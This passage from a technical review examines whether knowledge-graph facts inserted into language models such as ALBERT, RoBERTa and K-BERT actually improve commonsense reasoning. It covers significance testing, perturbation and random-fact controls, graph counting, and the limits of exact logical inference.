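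The best test score, 96.70% with Synonym, is seven items above plain ALBERT, but it is partly luck because it is the highest of ten. A developer choosing a relation by development score would have picked HasContext and gained five items on the test set. Across the ten relations, the modified design's development and test scores are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1), though they should tend to rise together if some relations suited the task better than others.

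The modified design did beat plain ALBERT with every relation on both sets, which is some evidence for the gain. But every comparison uses the same single run of plain ALBERT, so if that run was unlucky, all ten relations would look helpful. The team also chose the number of triples for each relation on the development set, which biases the results on that set towards the systems with inserted facts.

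The official entry, an ensemble, scored 97.0%. Zhang and colleagues added the development data to the training data, split the combined set into five parts, and averaged the predicted probabilities of models trained on the different splits. They used triples from both IsA and Synonym, even though they had found that mixing relations lowered accuracy. The paper reports no comparable ensemble without the facts, so the facts' contribution to the 97.0% is unknown.

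### The winning entry in Subtask B

Zhao and colleagues added knowledge to RoBERTa-large by inserting facts and by using the graph encoder described earlier. They wrote each inserted triple as a template sentence, such as "Sugar is used to sweetening coffee", and attached it to the word it was about, as in K-BERT.

They tested a third addition, the internal sharing mechanism, which uses no outside knowledge. While RoBERTa learns the task, it also learns to predict each token of its input from its own output, and a learned weight balances the two goals. The table gives accuracy in percent for the additions alone and in combination.

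| Added to RoBERTa-large | A, development | A, test | B, development | B, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.68 | 94.5 | 91.13 | 92.9 |
| Internal sharing | 96.19 | 95.3 | 92.18 | 93.7 |
| Inserted facts | 96.39 | 95.4 | 92.37 | 91.9 |
| Graph encoder | 95.99 | 95.4 | 92.78 | 93.3 |
| Inserted facts and graph encoder | 96.19 | 95.9 | 91.57 | 92.3 |
| Internal sharing and inserted facts | 96.39 | 95.3 | 91.27 | 91.9 |
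| Internal sharing and graph encoder | 95.89 | 95.2 | 92.68 | 93.0 |
| All three | 96.09 | 95.3 | 91.98 | 91.8 |

Inserted facts raised test accuracy on Subtask A by 0.9 points, or by 1.4 when combined with the graph encoder. These are the largest gains from a knowledge graph in the contest papers. However, internal sharing raised accuracy by 0.8 points without any added knowledge. The six versions that use ConceptNet average 95.4%, only 0.1 points more than internal sharing alone. As with ALBERT, every variant beat the one plain run, which suggests that the plain run scored a little low.

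In Subtask B, by contrast, all four versions with inserted facts scored 0.6 to 1.1 points below plain RoBERTa, while the three versions without inserted facts scored above it. This is probably because Subtask B already supplies the knowledge. One of the options for the elephant states that an elephant is much bigger than a fridge, and the model only has to recognise that this is the relevant point. More facts about elephants and fridges then make the input longer but add little useful information.

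The winning entry in Subtask B, which scored 95.0%, contained no inserted facts. Zhao and colleagues list it as a combination of RoBERTa-large with internal sharing, plain RoBERTa-large and plain ALBERT. The same combination came second in Subtask A with 96.7%. Wang and colleagues credited both winning teams' results partly to K-BERT and concluded that such methods can incorporate outside knowledge effectively, but the winning team's own results contradict this for Subtask B.

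Training on CommonsenseQA and on sentences generated from ConceptNet before the task also had mixed effects. It lowered test accuracy on Subtask A from 94.5% to 94.0% and raised it on Subtask B from 92.9% to 93.6%.

The test scores in the table may also be somewhat too high. Zhao and colleagues write that they saved each model "at the time of the highest test accuracy". They may have meant development accuracy, but if not, each score is the best of several training epochs.

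### The same encoders in other teams' hands

Jon and colleagues tested several encoders on Subtask A without a knowledge graph. BERT-base scored 81.2%, RoBERTa-base 85.9%, RoBERTa-large 91.7% and the largest ALBERT 95.4%. Replacing BERT-base with ALBERT gained 14.2 points, about ten times the largest gain from ConceptNet.

The other teams' scores for the same encoders, also without facts, were often quite different:

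| Encoder | Jon and colleagues | Others |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 81.2 | 89.1 (baseline listed by Zhao and colleagues) |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.7 | 94.5 (Zhao and colleagues), 95.3 (Wan and Huang) |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 95.4 | 96.0 (Zhang and colleagues) |

The plain RoBERTa-large scores from Jon's and Zhao's teams differ by 2.8 points, twice the largest gain from adding facts. Including Wan and Huang's plain RoBERTa-large, which scored 95.3%, widens the spread to 3.6 points. That score is within one test item of the score for Zhao and colleagues' version with inserted facts.

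Part of the difference probably comes from the input format. Jon and colleagues put both statements into one sequence, so the model has to learn that their order doesn't matter. The other teams in the table scored each statement separately and picked the more plausible one, so the order can't affect the answer. The amount of training data differed too. Wan and Huang added the organisers' trial set, which has 2,021 pairs according to *CS-NLP team at SemEval-2020 Task 4* (2020). Zhang's team also added it and, after removing duplicates and faulty pairs, had 10,770 training items instead of 10,000.

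Wan and Huang also tested a different kind of inserted knowledge, appending Wiktionary definitions of each statement's keywords. On Subtask A, this raised development accuracy from 95.7% to 96.3% but lowered test accuracy from 95.3% to 94.1%. On Subtask B, Zhao and colleagues' inserted facts raised development accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered test accuracy by 1.0. A gain of about a point on one set of a thousand ComVE items can evidently become a loss on another.

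For Subtask B, rewording the input helped Wan and Huang more than adding definitions did. Development accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.2% when they wrote that the statement "is absurd" and joined it to each reason with "because". It fell to 92.4% when they also added definitions.

### Is half a point more than chance?

If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

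SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For an accuracy of 96% on 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000) = 0.0062, or about 0.6 points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 96.0% is compatible with a true accuracy between roughly 94.8% and 97.2%. The top ten scores in Subtask A all fall within that range, from 97.0% for Zhang and colleagues down to 94.8%.

This calculation is too pessimistic for comparing two models, because they answered the same items. Most items are easy for both models and some are hard for both. These don't help tell the models apart, so a paired test uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. Let b be the number that only the model with facts answers correctly, and c the number that only the plain model does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the facts are useless, each of the b + c disagreements is equally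 likely to go either way. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c.

None of the contest papers gives b and c. Ngo, Tu and Ngo (2022), in *Autoencoding Language Model Based Ensemble Learning for Commonsense Validation and Explanation*, provide counts of this kind for three encoders without a knowledge base. On Subtask A, their RoBERTa scored 95.9% and their DeBERTa, a later encoder, 96.7%. The counts imply that DeBERTa alone was right on 22 items and RoBERTa alone on 14. Fair coin tosses would give a split this uneven about 24% of the time, so an 0.8-point lead on this test set is weak evidence that DeBERTa is better. (The counts don't fit the score printed for their third encoder, ELECTRA, but they do fit the other two.)

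By the same test, a gain of five items, the average for Zhang and colleagues' design, can't reach the usual 5% significance level. Even if the plain model won none of the disagreements, a 5–0 split has a probability of 6.25%. The seven-item gain with Synonym would be significant only if the two models disagreed on nine items or fewer, for example 8 to 1. Zhao and colleagues' 14-item gain from facts and graph encoder would be significant with up to 44 disagreements. A total that low is quite possible, since plain RoBERTa made 55 errors and the improved version 41. But that was the best of seven variants, and the same variant lost six items on Subtask B.

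In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) inserted one random adjective or adverb into ComVE statements and found that four chat models changed their answers at rates between 2.0% and 6.2%, or 20 to 62 items per thousand. Those models were not fine-tuned on ComVE, so ALBERT may well change its answers less often. Still, if one arbitrary word can change 20 answers, inserting a whole triple would probably produce more than nine disagreements.

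A paired test also accounts only for chance in the choice of test items. Fine-tuning the same encoder with a different random seed gives a slightly different model, so a team would have to train each version several times and report the spread to separate the effect of the facts from that of the seed. Bhana and van Zyl did this for K-BERT in English, but the contest papers contain one score per configuration.

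Better reporting would have helped, but the test set is also too small to detect a small gain reliably. If facts really add half a percentage point and the two models disagree on 3% of items, a paired test needs about 9,400 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level. That is more than nine times as many as ComVE has.

### The room left below human accuracy

Human accuracy was 99.1% on Subtask A and 97.8% on Subtask B. Zhao and colleagues attribute both figures to the contest's pilot study, *Does It Make Sense?* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2019). The contest report notes that people answered questions from the trial data, not the test data, so the comparison with the systems is approximate.

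If the human figure holds for the Subtask A test, people would make about 9 errors on it, compared with 40 for plain ALBERT. Adding facts could therefore have corrected at most about 31 errors, and it corrected five to seven. Some of the 31 probably can't be corrected with any triple. Jon and colleagues checked the 28 errors that their best system made on the Subtask A development set and found one label plainly wrong, for the pair "Some mammals are born with two paws" and "Every mammal is born with two paws". In several others, both statements or neither made sense. For Subtask B, they considered 17 of 58 errors problematic.

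Other errors do look like missing knowledge. Five development items contain "birth" or "born", and the system's answer differed from the label on four, including the one with the wrong label. It preferred "The horse gave birth to a puppy" to "The horse gave birth to a little horse". A fact about foals might have helped, but "horse" and "birth" are common words, so the rare-word rule that Zhang and colleagues used would probably skip both.

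Later systems nearly matched, then beat, the winning scores without using a graph. After the contest, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *LMVE at SemEval-2020 Task 4*, reached 94.9% on Subtask B, one item short of the winning score, with an ALBERT system that used hint sentences and transferred training between the subtasks. In 2022, Ngo and colleagues combined RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ELECTRA, after extra training on a large set of inference problems, and beat both winners with 97.9% on Subtask A and 95.4% on Subtask B.

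Wang and Atanasova later gave the 1,000 Subtask A test items to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, without training them on the task or supplying any facts. Llama 3.1 scored 90.8%, Mistral scored 94.5%, and Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 both scored 96.7%, the same score Zhang and colleagues got with their best single relation. The test items had been public for years by then, so the models may have seen some of them in pretraining.

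## Whether the models use what the facts say

Adding facts can raise a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use their content. The extra input may act as a regulariser, as Bauer and Bansal suspected on PhysicalIQA, where facts helped more when the model got them only in training. Finding a match in the graph can also be a hint, for example that a string is a name. Or the version with facts may have had a luckier training run. To check whether a model uses the facts' content, researchers corrupt the supplied facts and measure whether accuracy changes, which they call a perturbation test.

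### How to read a perturbation test

In one design, researchers train the model on the true facts, freeze its weights, and corrupt the facts only at test time. If accuracy falls to the level of a model without facts, that suggests the trained model relied on whatever the corruption destroyed. However, accuracy may also fall just because the model was never trained on corrupted facts. If accuracy holds, the model either relied on something that survived the corruption or did not use the graph.

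In the other design, researchers train and test one copy of the model on matching facts and another on random ones. If the copies score the same, the content of the facts did not produce the gain. The copy with matching facts may still use their content, but it gets no net benefit.

The effect of corrupting a fact also depends on which part changes. In (child, AtLocation, classroom), changing the relation leaves the two concepts connected, while changing the tail breaks the connection. A model that only checks whether a question and an option are linked would be affected by the second change but not the first.

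### Graph encoders

Most of these tests used systems that don't insert triples into the text but rely on a graph encoder, the kind of separate network that Zhao and colleagues ran alongside RoBERTa for ComVE. Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *SalKG*, describe the common structure:

x = f_text(question, option)
g = f_graph(G, x)
score = f_task(x ⊕ g)

Here x is the text vector from BERT or RoBERTa, G is the piece of the graph retrieved for that question and option, and g is the graph vector. ⊕ means joining the two vectors end to end, and a small network f_task turns the result into a score. The system picks the option with the highest score. A comparison model without a graph computes its score from x alone.

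G starts from the concepts mentioned in the text. For the question "What would you put in a teakettle?" and the option "water", these are "put", "teakettle" and "water". MHGRN (multi-hop graph relation network) adds their direct neighbours and passes information between nodes along the edges. RN (relation network) takes all paths of up to two edges between a question concept and an option concept, turns each path into a vector, and combines the vectors with attention weights.

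Those weights were also meant to explain the model's answers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued that attention over graph paths made *KagNet*, an early system of this kind, transparent and its inferences trustworthy. A user could read the path with the highest weight as the reason for the answer. This assumes that the model uses the path as a person would.

### Corrupting ConceptNet

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested that assumption on RN and MHGRN, both with the smaller BERT as text encoder. They trained each model with the true ConceptNet, froze it, and then corrupted every edge of the graph in one of five ways:

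- Relation swapping picks two edges at random and exchanges their relations.
- Relation replacement gives an edge the relation that a separate scoring model considers least plausible for its two concepts.
- Edge rewiring replaces the tail with a concept that is not a neighbour of the head.
- Edge deletion removes all but ten edges of the entire graph.
- The learned corruption also replaces relations, but a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses them. It earns a reward when the frozen model still answers correctly, and it may pick only from implausible relations.

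The experiments used CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a set of four-option elementary science questions, with ConceptNet as the knowledge graph for both. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph (separate model) | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
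| True graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edges rewired | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Edges deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned corruption | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, four of the five corruptions removed the gain from the graph, although the paper's abstract emphasises that a corrupted graph can maintain performance. The true graph raised MHGRN's accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 47 of the 1,241 test questions. Swapping relations at random removed all of that gain, so the trained model did depend on the relations for this dataset. Deleting the edges left MHGRN 2.4 points worse than a model that had never had a graph.

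The learned corruption kept 2.1 of MHGRN's 3.8 points. The scoring model, which rates plausibility from 0 to 1, gave the average edge 0.94 in the true graph and 0.31 after this corruption. Random swapping lowered plausibility only to 0.83 but reduced accuracy more. These figures support Raman and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not use the graph as people do. The figures do not show that the models ignore relations, because the program was searching for nonsensical labels that happened to leave the frozen model's answers correct.

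The result was quite different on OpenBookQA. The graph raised MHGRN's accuracy by 6.0 points, or 30 of the 500 test questions, and no corruption of the graph lowered it by more than one point. Even with ten edges left in all of ConceptNet, MHGRN scored 67.6%. With so few edges, almost no question can have had a relevant fact, so the gain cannot have come from facts that the model received at test time. When Raman and colleagues replaced the graph vector with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4%.

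Part of this gain may come from the text encoder, which trained alongside the graph encoder and may have ended up with better weights. Part may come from a baseline that scored low by chance. Chan and colleagues tried the same combination of the smaller BERT, MHGRN and OpenBookQA, and their best runs scored 53.6% without the graph and 53.2% with it. Their plain BERT scored 8.4 points below the one in the earlier paper.

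CommonsenseQA's questions were written from ConceptNet, so the graph's relations often bear on them. OpenBookQA's science questions were not, so a model trained on them has less to gain from learning what the relations mean.

Three people rated the paths that MHGRN's attention weighted most highly on 30 questions per benchmark that it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CommonsenseQA paths from the true graph averaged 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance to the question and option. Paths from the graph with the learned corruption averaged 0.35 and 0.12. One of the better paths linked "print" to "handwritten" by Antonym, for a question about someone who wanted his cards to be more personal. The learned corruption changed the relation to NotDesires.

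This is only modest evidence against reading the paths as explanations, because the raters agreed with each other only slightly. They also rated the best path for every option, including the wrong ones, and paths to wrong options are less likely to look relevant.

### Counting links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, tested which parts of graph encoders are needed. They retrained three systems with a method that prunes unneeded weights, and accuracy rose slightly on all three. The pruning removed the vectors that represent each concept and most of the part that decides which neighbours to attend to, but kept much of the part that encodes the type of each edge.

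They then built a system with only that part, the Graph Soft Counter. It works as follows:

1. A small network gives each edge a number between 0 and 1. The number depends only on the relation and on the types of the two nodes, for example whether a node comes from the question or the option.
2. Each edge adds the current value of the node it starts from, which is 0 at the beginning.
3. Each node's new value is the sum of its incoming edges.
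4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 once, then reads off the value of a node that represents the question and option as a whole. It adds this to the text encoder's score.

The counter has no information about whether a node stands for whales or fridges. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of graph encoders that use the same text encoder, RoBERTa-large. *QA-GNN* (2021) describes the strongest of the earlier systems.

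| Graph component | Trainable parameters | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.0 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5 | 70.3 |

An even simpler version, which counts how often each type of edge occurs and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA. It did best when the retrieved part of the graph included only the concepts that appear in the question and the answer option.

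Counting can work because retrieval has already matched facts to the question and its candidate answers. In the revolving-door question, a model that counts edges would favour the bank for its extra link to "security", but the spurious edge from "security" to "department" would also count towards the department store. Whether counting amounts to using the facts depends partly on how "using" is defined. The count depends on which edges people recorded and on their relations, which is consistent with random swapping hurting performance on CommonsenseQA. But counting does not resemble reasoning from a fact's content. It would help little with a false statement such as "all whales are small", where the useful fact is the one that contradicts the statement.

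Graph networks can, however, learn to follow several edges when a task requires it. In a *QA-GNN* test on logical queries, such as finding the president of a European country that has never held the World Cup, the graph network clearly beat a text-only model. *QA-GNN* concludes that the graph gives the model a scaffold for reasoning about the things a question mentions. But the test does not show that the network follows several edges on CommonsenseQA, where counting does at least as well.

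Wang and colleagues also show how much results vary by chance. Two training runs of the same counter each get about 74% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, but both are right on only 69%. On roughly 5% of the questions, then, the first run is right and the second is wrong, and on roughly another 5% the reverse is true. Each of these shares is as large as many of the gains in this literature. Wang and colleagues report averages over several runs, which are steadier.

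### Matching facts against random ones

The K-BERT paper does not compare matching triples with random ones. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did so in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*. They trained and tested K-BERT with the matching triples, with triples drawn at random from the same graph, and with random numbers (Gaussian noise) in place of the facts. The scores below are F1 percentages averaged over five runs.

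| Entity recognition task and graph | Plain BERT | Matching facts | Random facts | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, MedicalKG | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| Medical records, HowNet | 92.5 | 93.51 | 93.52 | 93.73 |
| Medical records, CN-DBpedia | 92.5 | 93.48 | 93.55 | 93.80 |
| Financial news, HowNet | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| Financial news, CN-DBpedia | 86.1 | 87.37 | 87.46 | 87.10 |

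Random triples beat matching ones in three of the five rows, and none of the differences is larger than the usual variation between runs. Even with MedicalKG, whose triples almost name the label the model must predict, random triples produced 1.4 of the 1.5 points gained over plain BERT. That gain is uncertain because Fu and colleagues copied BERT's scores from the K-BERT paper instead of rerunning it. If the random triples were still inserted after words that matched the graph, the model would also still have had a hint that those words were names.

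The pattern held for four systems that inject vectors for named entities instead of text. ERNIE, for example, scored 75.33 with matching entities and 75.37 with random ones on an entity-typing task. In a separate check closer to the frozen design, Fu and colleagues gave a trained ERNIE the matching entities and then random ones. It gave the same answer more than 99.6% of the time on TACRED, a task of naming the relation between two entities.

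ERNIE did use the facts on one dataset, FewRel, where it scored 87.9 with matching entities and 85.6 with random ones. The task in FewRel is to identify the relation between two entities, and the relations come from Wikidata, the graph that supplied ERNIE's vectors. Those vectors are trained so that the difference between two entities' vectors approximates the relation between them. The injected knowledge may therefore contain the label. The result still shows that the test can detect when a model uses its facts.

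To explain the rest, Fu and colleagues hypothesise that injection works as data augmentation, in which varied or noisy input keeps a model from memorising its training examples. Matching facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap between ERNIE's errors on training data and on new data. The hypothesis agrees with Bauer and Bansal's guess about PhysicalIQA.

Their remedy is to insert less and simpler knowledge. For each named thing, they append its title, its type and a broader concept from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of 117,000 concepts. A sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat gets "Grumpy Cat cat animal". On FewRel, BERT scored 87.3 with matching concepts, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 with none. The gap between matching and random concepts is clear, but part of it arose because the random concepts did harm. On TACRED, matching concepts led random ones by 5.5 points,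 but the random version varied by almost nine points between runs, and the lead over plain BERT was half a point. On entity typing, the lead over random concepts was 0.4 points. They also tested ChatGPT on 50 TACRED questions, and it got 46 right with concepts and 44 without.

None of the published comparisons covers a commonsense benchmark. However, Zhang's team found a similar result on ComVE, where changing which ConceptNet relation the inserted facts came from made almost no difference.

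### Teaching a model when to ignore the graph

If a graph helps on some questions and hurts on others, a model should gain from knowing when to use it. Chan and colleagues compared BERT's answers on CommonsenseQA with and without a graph encoder. The graph raised overall accuracy only from 55.4% to 56.7%, but it changed the result on many more questions. BERT answered 10.6% of the questions correctly only with the graph, and 9.4% only without it. Choosing the better version for each question would raise accuracy to 66.1%.

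Their method, SalKG, trains such a judge. For each option in the training data, it compares the probability that the two versions assign to the option:

s = p_graph − p_plain, if the option is correct
s = p_plain − p_graph, if the option is wrong

If s is above a small threshold (0.01), the graph helped, and the option gets the label 1. Otherwise it gets 0. A third network learns to predict this label from the question and the graph, and its prediction ŷ, between 0 and 1, mixes the two versions:

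score = ŷ · score_graph + (1 − ŷ) · score_plain

SalKG can also label individual nodes or paths. It removes one from the graph and measures how much the probability of the correct answer drops, then trains the model's attention to favour the parts that mattered most. The hybrid version uses both kinds of label.

Averaged over several runs on CommonsenseQA, RoBERTa with RN scored 71.4% with the graph always on and 74.1% with the hybrid. With MHGRN the gain was much smaller, from 73.1% to 73.4%. On OpenBookQA, RoBERTa alone scored 68.7%, adding the plain MHGRN graph raised that by 0.1 points, and the hybrid reached 70.2%. The judge also did better than versions trained on random labels, so its original labels contain some information about when the graph helps.

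Training only the attention to nodes and paths usually lowered accuracy, for example from 57.5% to 54.4% with BERT and MHGRN on CommonsenseQA. Chan and colleagues think this version overfits because it has to attend to particular parts of the graph even on questions where the whole graph is useless.

The ceiling of 66% probably overstates what any judge could achieve. Two runs of the same model also disagree on many questions, as the counter's runs did, and a perfect judge could raise its score by choosing the correct run even if the graph held no knowledge. In the run that Chan and colleagues broke down, the trained judge scored 56.7%, the same as the model that always used the graph. They also looked for signs that distinguish helpful graphs from unhelpful ones and found almost none. Both kinds had about the same number of nodes and density of links.

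### From graph encoders to inserted text

Some of these results may apply only to graph encoders. A graph encoder is trained from scratch, so it has to learn what each relation means from a few thousand questions, and the text encoder cannot attend to the facts. When a system writes the triples as text, a pretrained network processes them as words whose meanings it has already learned. This gives it more opportunity to use a fact's content, and also to be misled by it.

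Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Reasoning for Question Answering with Triplet Retrieval*, compared the two approaches using RoBERTa-large. They turned ConceptNet into about 2.2 million short sentences, searched these using the question and each answer option, reranked the results with another pretrained model, and added the top-ranked ones to the input. This scored 75.0% on CommonsenseQA, half a point above the counter, a difference within the variation between runs. On OpenBookQA it scored 74.9%, against 70.3% for the counter and 64.8% without facts.

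Li's team did not run a control with random facts, but they did vary how sentences were selected. Accuracy on OpenBookQA fell to 70.9% without the reranking step, so better-chosen sentences helped. This is hard to explain if the sentences act only as noise, and it is the best evidence among these studies that an encoder can use the content of inserted commonsense facts. The K-BERT results suggest the opposite, but they come from entity recognition, where a model can usually find a name without knowing any fact about it.

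The closest test for input insertion on commonsense tasks would be to freeze an encoder fine-tuned with inserted ConceptNet sentences, then swap the relations or tails in those sentences. Neither these studies nor the two ComVE teams that inserted facts did this. The counting result applies least to input insertion, since a text encoder has no built-in way to add up edges. A control with random facts is just as necessary here, because a regularising effect does not depend on how the facts enter the model.

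### Is robustness to bad facts a strength?

Raman and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, arguing that real graphs contain errors and that a model that stays accurate when the graph is noisy could be useful where clean data is too expensive. Designers of current systems also advertise robustness. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) describes a system that supplies graph paths to a large language model, and reports that the system kept about 92% of its F1 score when between 20% and 80% of the correct entities were replaced with similar wrong ones.

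A model that ignored its graph would keep 100% of its accuracy however the graph changed, so robustness is a strength only if the model also loses accuracy when the relevant facts are removed. On OpenBookQA, MHGRN lost very little. A model that doesn't respond to its facts also lacks the main practical advantage claimed for K-BERT, that users can correct the model by editing the graph.

Newer systems built on large language models do respond to the facts they get, sometimes too readily. *RAG Safety* (2025) reports that four such systems lost accuracy after attackers made even minor changes to the graph. Canedo ran two tests on large models that together distinguish useful robustness from a failure to use the facts at all. Canedo's 125 questions, each given with 50 triples, were about facts in Wikidata, so they test a different kind of knowledge from CommonsenseQA.

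In one test of six models, each question came with the triples meant for another question. When the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts, F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.579 to 0.005, mostly because the models declined to answer. When the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Almost all of the remaining score came from memory, since the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. The triples were irrelevant but did not contradict the right answer, so the test doesn't measure the effect of a plausible false fact.

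The other test, on four models, kept the triples that led to the answer and replaced the rest, about half of the 50, with unrelated ones. F1 changed by only 0.003, although the models cited irrelevant triples as evidence slightly more often.

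## Exact inference over a knowledge base, and what insertion gives up

Exact inference returns an answer only if the stored facts and rules entail it, which means that the answer can't be false while all of them are true. If they entail neither a statement nor its opposite, the result is "unknown". Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, write this as a function of a statement c and a body of knowledge Z:

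T(c, Z) = True, if Z ⊢ c
T(c, Z) = False, if Z ⊢ ¬c
T(c, Z) = Unknown, if neither holds

Z ⊢ c means that c has a proof from Z, and ¬c is the opposite of c. (In probability theory, "exact inference" means something else, namely computing a model's probabilities without approximation.)

Encoders with inserted facts have no equivalent of "unknown" and always pick an option, even if none of the facts is relevant to the question.

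### Forward chaining on a small family

Suppose a knowledge base holds three facts, where parent(x, y) means that x is a parent of y:

- parent(Ada, Ben)
- parent(Ada, Cara)
- parent(Ben, Dan)

It also holds three rules:

- grandparent(x, z) if parent(x, y) and parent(y, z)
- sibling(y, z) if parent(x, y) and parent(x, z), and y and z are different people
- aunt-or-uncle(x, z) if sibling(x, y) and parent(y, z)

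Forward chaining starts from the facts, applies every rule wherever its conditions hold, and adds the conclusions to the facts. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing new.

1. In the first pass, the grandparent rule fits Ada, Ben and Dan, so the program adds grandparent(Ada, Dan). Ada is also a parent of both Ben and Cara, so it adds sibling(Ben, Cara) and sibling(Cara, Ben).
2. In the second pass, the new sibling facts let the last rule apply, and the program adds aunt-or-uncle(Cara, Dan).
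3. The third pass adds nothing, so the program stops with seven facts.

Anyone who doubts that Cara is Dan's aunt can trace the conclusion back through two rules to the three original facts.

If someone asks whether Cara is Dan's grandparent, the program finds no proof. It can't answer "no" either, because none of these rules has a negative conclusion. Many databases treat everything they can't derive as false, which works for a complete list such as a company's payroll. In a commonsense knowledge base, which is missing many facts, this would make the program answer "no" whenever it couldn't derive a true fact.

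### Soundness, completeness and cost

An inference method is sound if everything it concludes follows from the facts and rules, and complete if it finds everything that follows. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that asserts every possible statement is complete. Forward chaining is both sound and complete for simple if-then rules like the ones above.

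Sound inference can still produce false conclusions. If someone entered parent(Ada, Ben) by mistake, all four derived facts would be unfounded, but the program would still return each with a valid proof.

For a fixed set of simple rules, the work of inference grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. The grandparent rule has three variables, so four people give 4³ = 64 combinations to check, and a million people give 10¹⁸. Real programs avoid checking most combinations by looking up each child's children. The work can grow exponentially with the size of the rules, but people usually write short rules.

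Inference is harder in more expressive logics. Propositional logic combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", and 50 statements have about 10¹⁵ combinations of true and false. Modern solvers skip most of them, but no known method is fast on every problem. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there exists". It has complete proof methods, which find a proof whenever one exists, but Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a statement follows. If it doesn't follow, the search for a proof may run forever without returning even "unknown".

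Inference over knowledge graphs is fast because triples can express so little. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". All Swedes share one king but not one mother. First-order logic shows this difference, because one sentence begins "there is a king such that for every Swede" and the other "for every Swede there is a mother". As triples they would be (Swede, HasA, king) and (Swede, HasA, mother), which don't show it. According to Lenat and Marcus, a logic as expressive as English makes inference far too slow, so most symbolic systems use a less expressive one.

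### Gaps, wording, exceptions and long chains

Suppose a knowledge base contains (elephant, HasProperty, big) and a rule that one thing fits into another only if it is smaller. Exact inference cannot rule out John's elephant in the fridge, because the base has no size for the fridge and "big" is not a comparison. It returns "unknown" for both ComVE statements. Adding the fact that fridges are smaller than elephants would rule out the elephant statement, but someone has to enter that fact.

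ComVE requires a choice, so an exact system would have to guess whenever it got "unknown". If it settled a share s of the items correctly and guessed on the rest, its expected accuracy would be

accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 2

The system would have to settle 92% of the items to match plain ALBERT's 96.0% accuracy on Subtask A. That would be hard with a graph such as ConceptNet, which has fewer than three triples per English node.

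Wording is also a problem, because a rule about fridges doesn't apply to a sentence about a refrigerator unless the base links the two words. A program also has to translate every question into the base's terms. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, tested how well this translation works with 15,000 "why" questions about people, places and events. One question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. One accepted answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979. Toroghi and colleagues made sure that Wikidata contains every fact the questions require.

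The questions are split into halves by how much information Wikidata has about the people and things in them. The table gives the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct.

| Method | Little-documented half | Well-documented half |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 translates the question into an exact Wikidata query | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.1 answers by itself | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| OpenAI's o3 answers by itself | 67.9 | 68.5 |

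Having all the facts was clearly not enough, partly because a query can only return what the graph contains. Wikidata has An's year of birth but no rule that people can't vote before they are born. The test therefore measures both missing rules and bad translation, without separating them.

Exceptions cause a different failure. If a knowledge base states that every bird flies, that penguins are birds, and that penguins don't fly, it contradicts itself. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, including that elephants fit into fridges. People could list the exceptions in the rule, but the list would have to include ostriches, chicks, and birds with broken wings, and would never be complete.

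Lenat and Marcus therefore treat almost all everyday knowledge as true by default. They point out that even the rule that every person has an older biological mother must have exceptions, because otherwise there would have been infinitely many people. With default rules, a system concludes that a bird flies until it has a more specific fact to the contrary. The disadvantage is that the system has to look for exceptions before each step, and a new fact can overturn old answers.

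Errors also compound along a chain of reasoning. ATOMIC's checkers judged 86.2% of its inferences valid. If errors are independent, a chain of three such inferences would be right only 0.862³ = 64% of the time. A system that treats every stored fact as true doesn't show this uncertainty, so a conclusion from ten unreliable steps looks as certain as one from a single reliable step.

### Cyc

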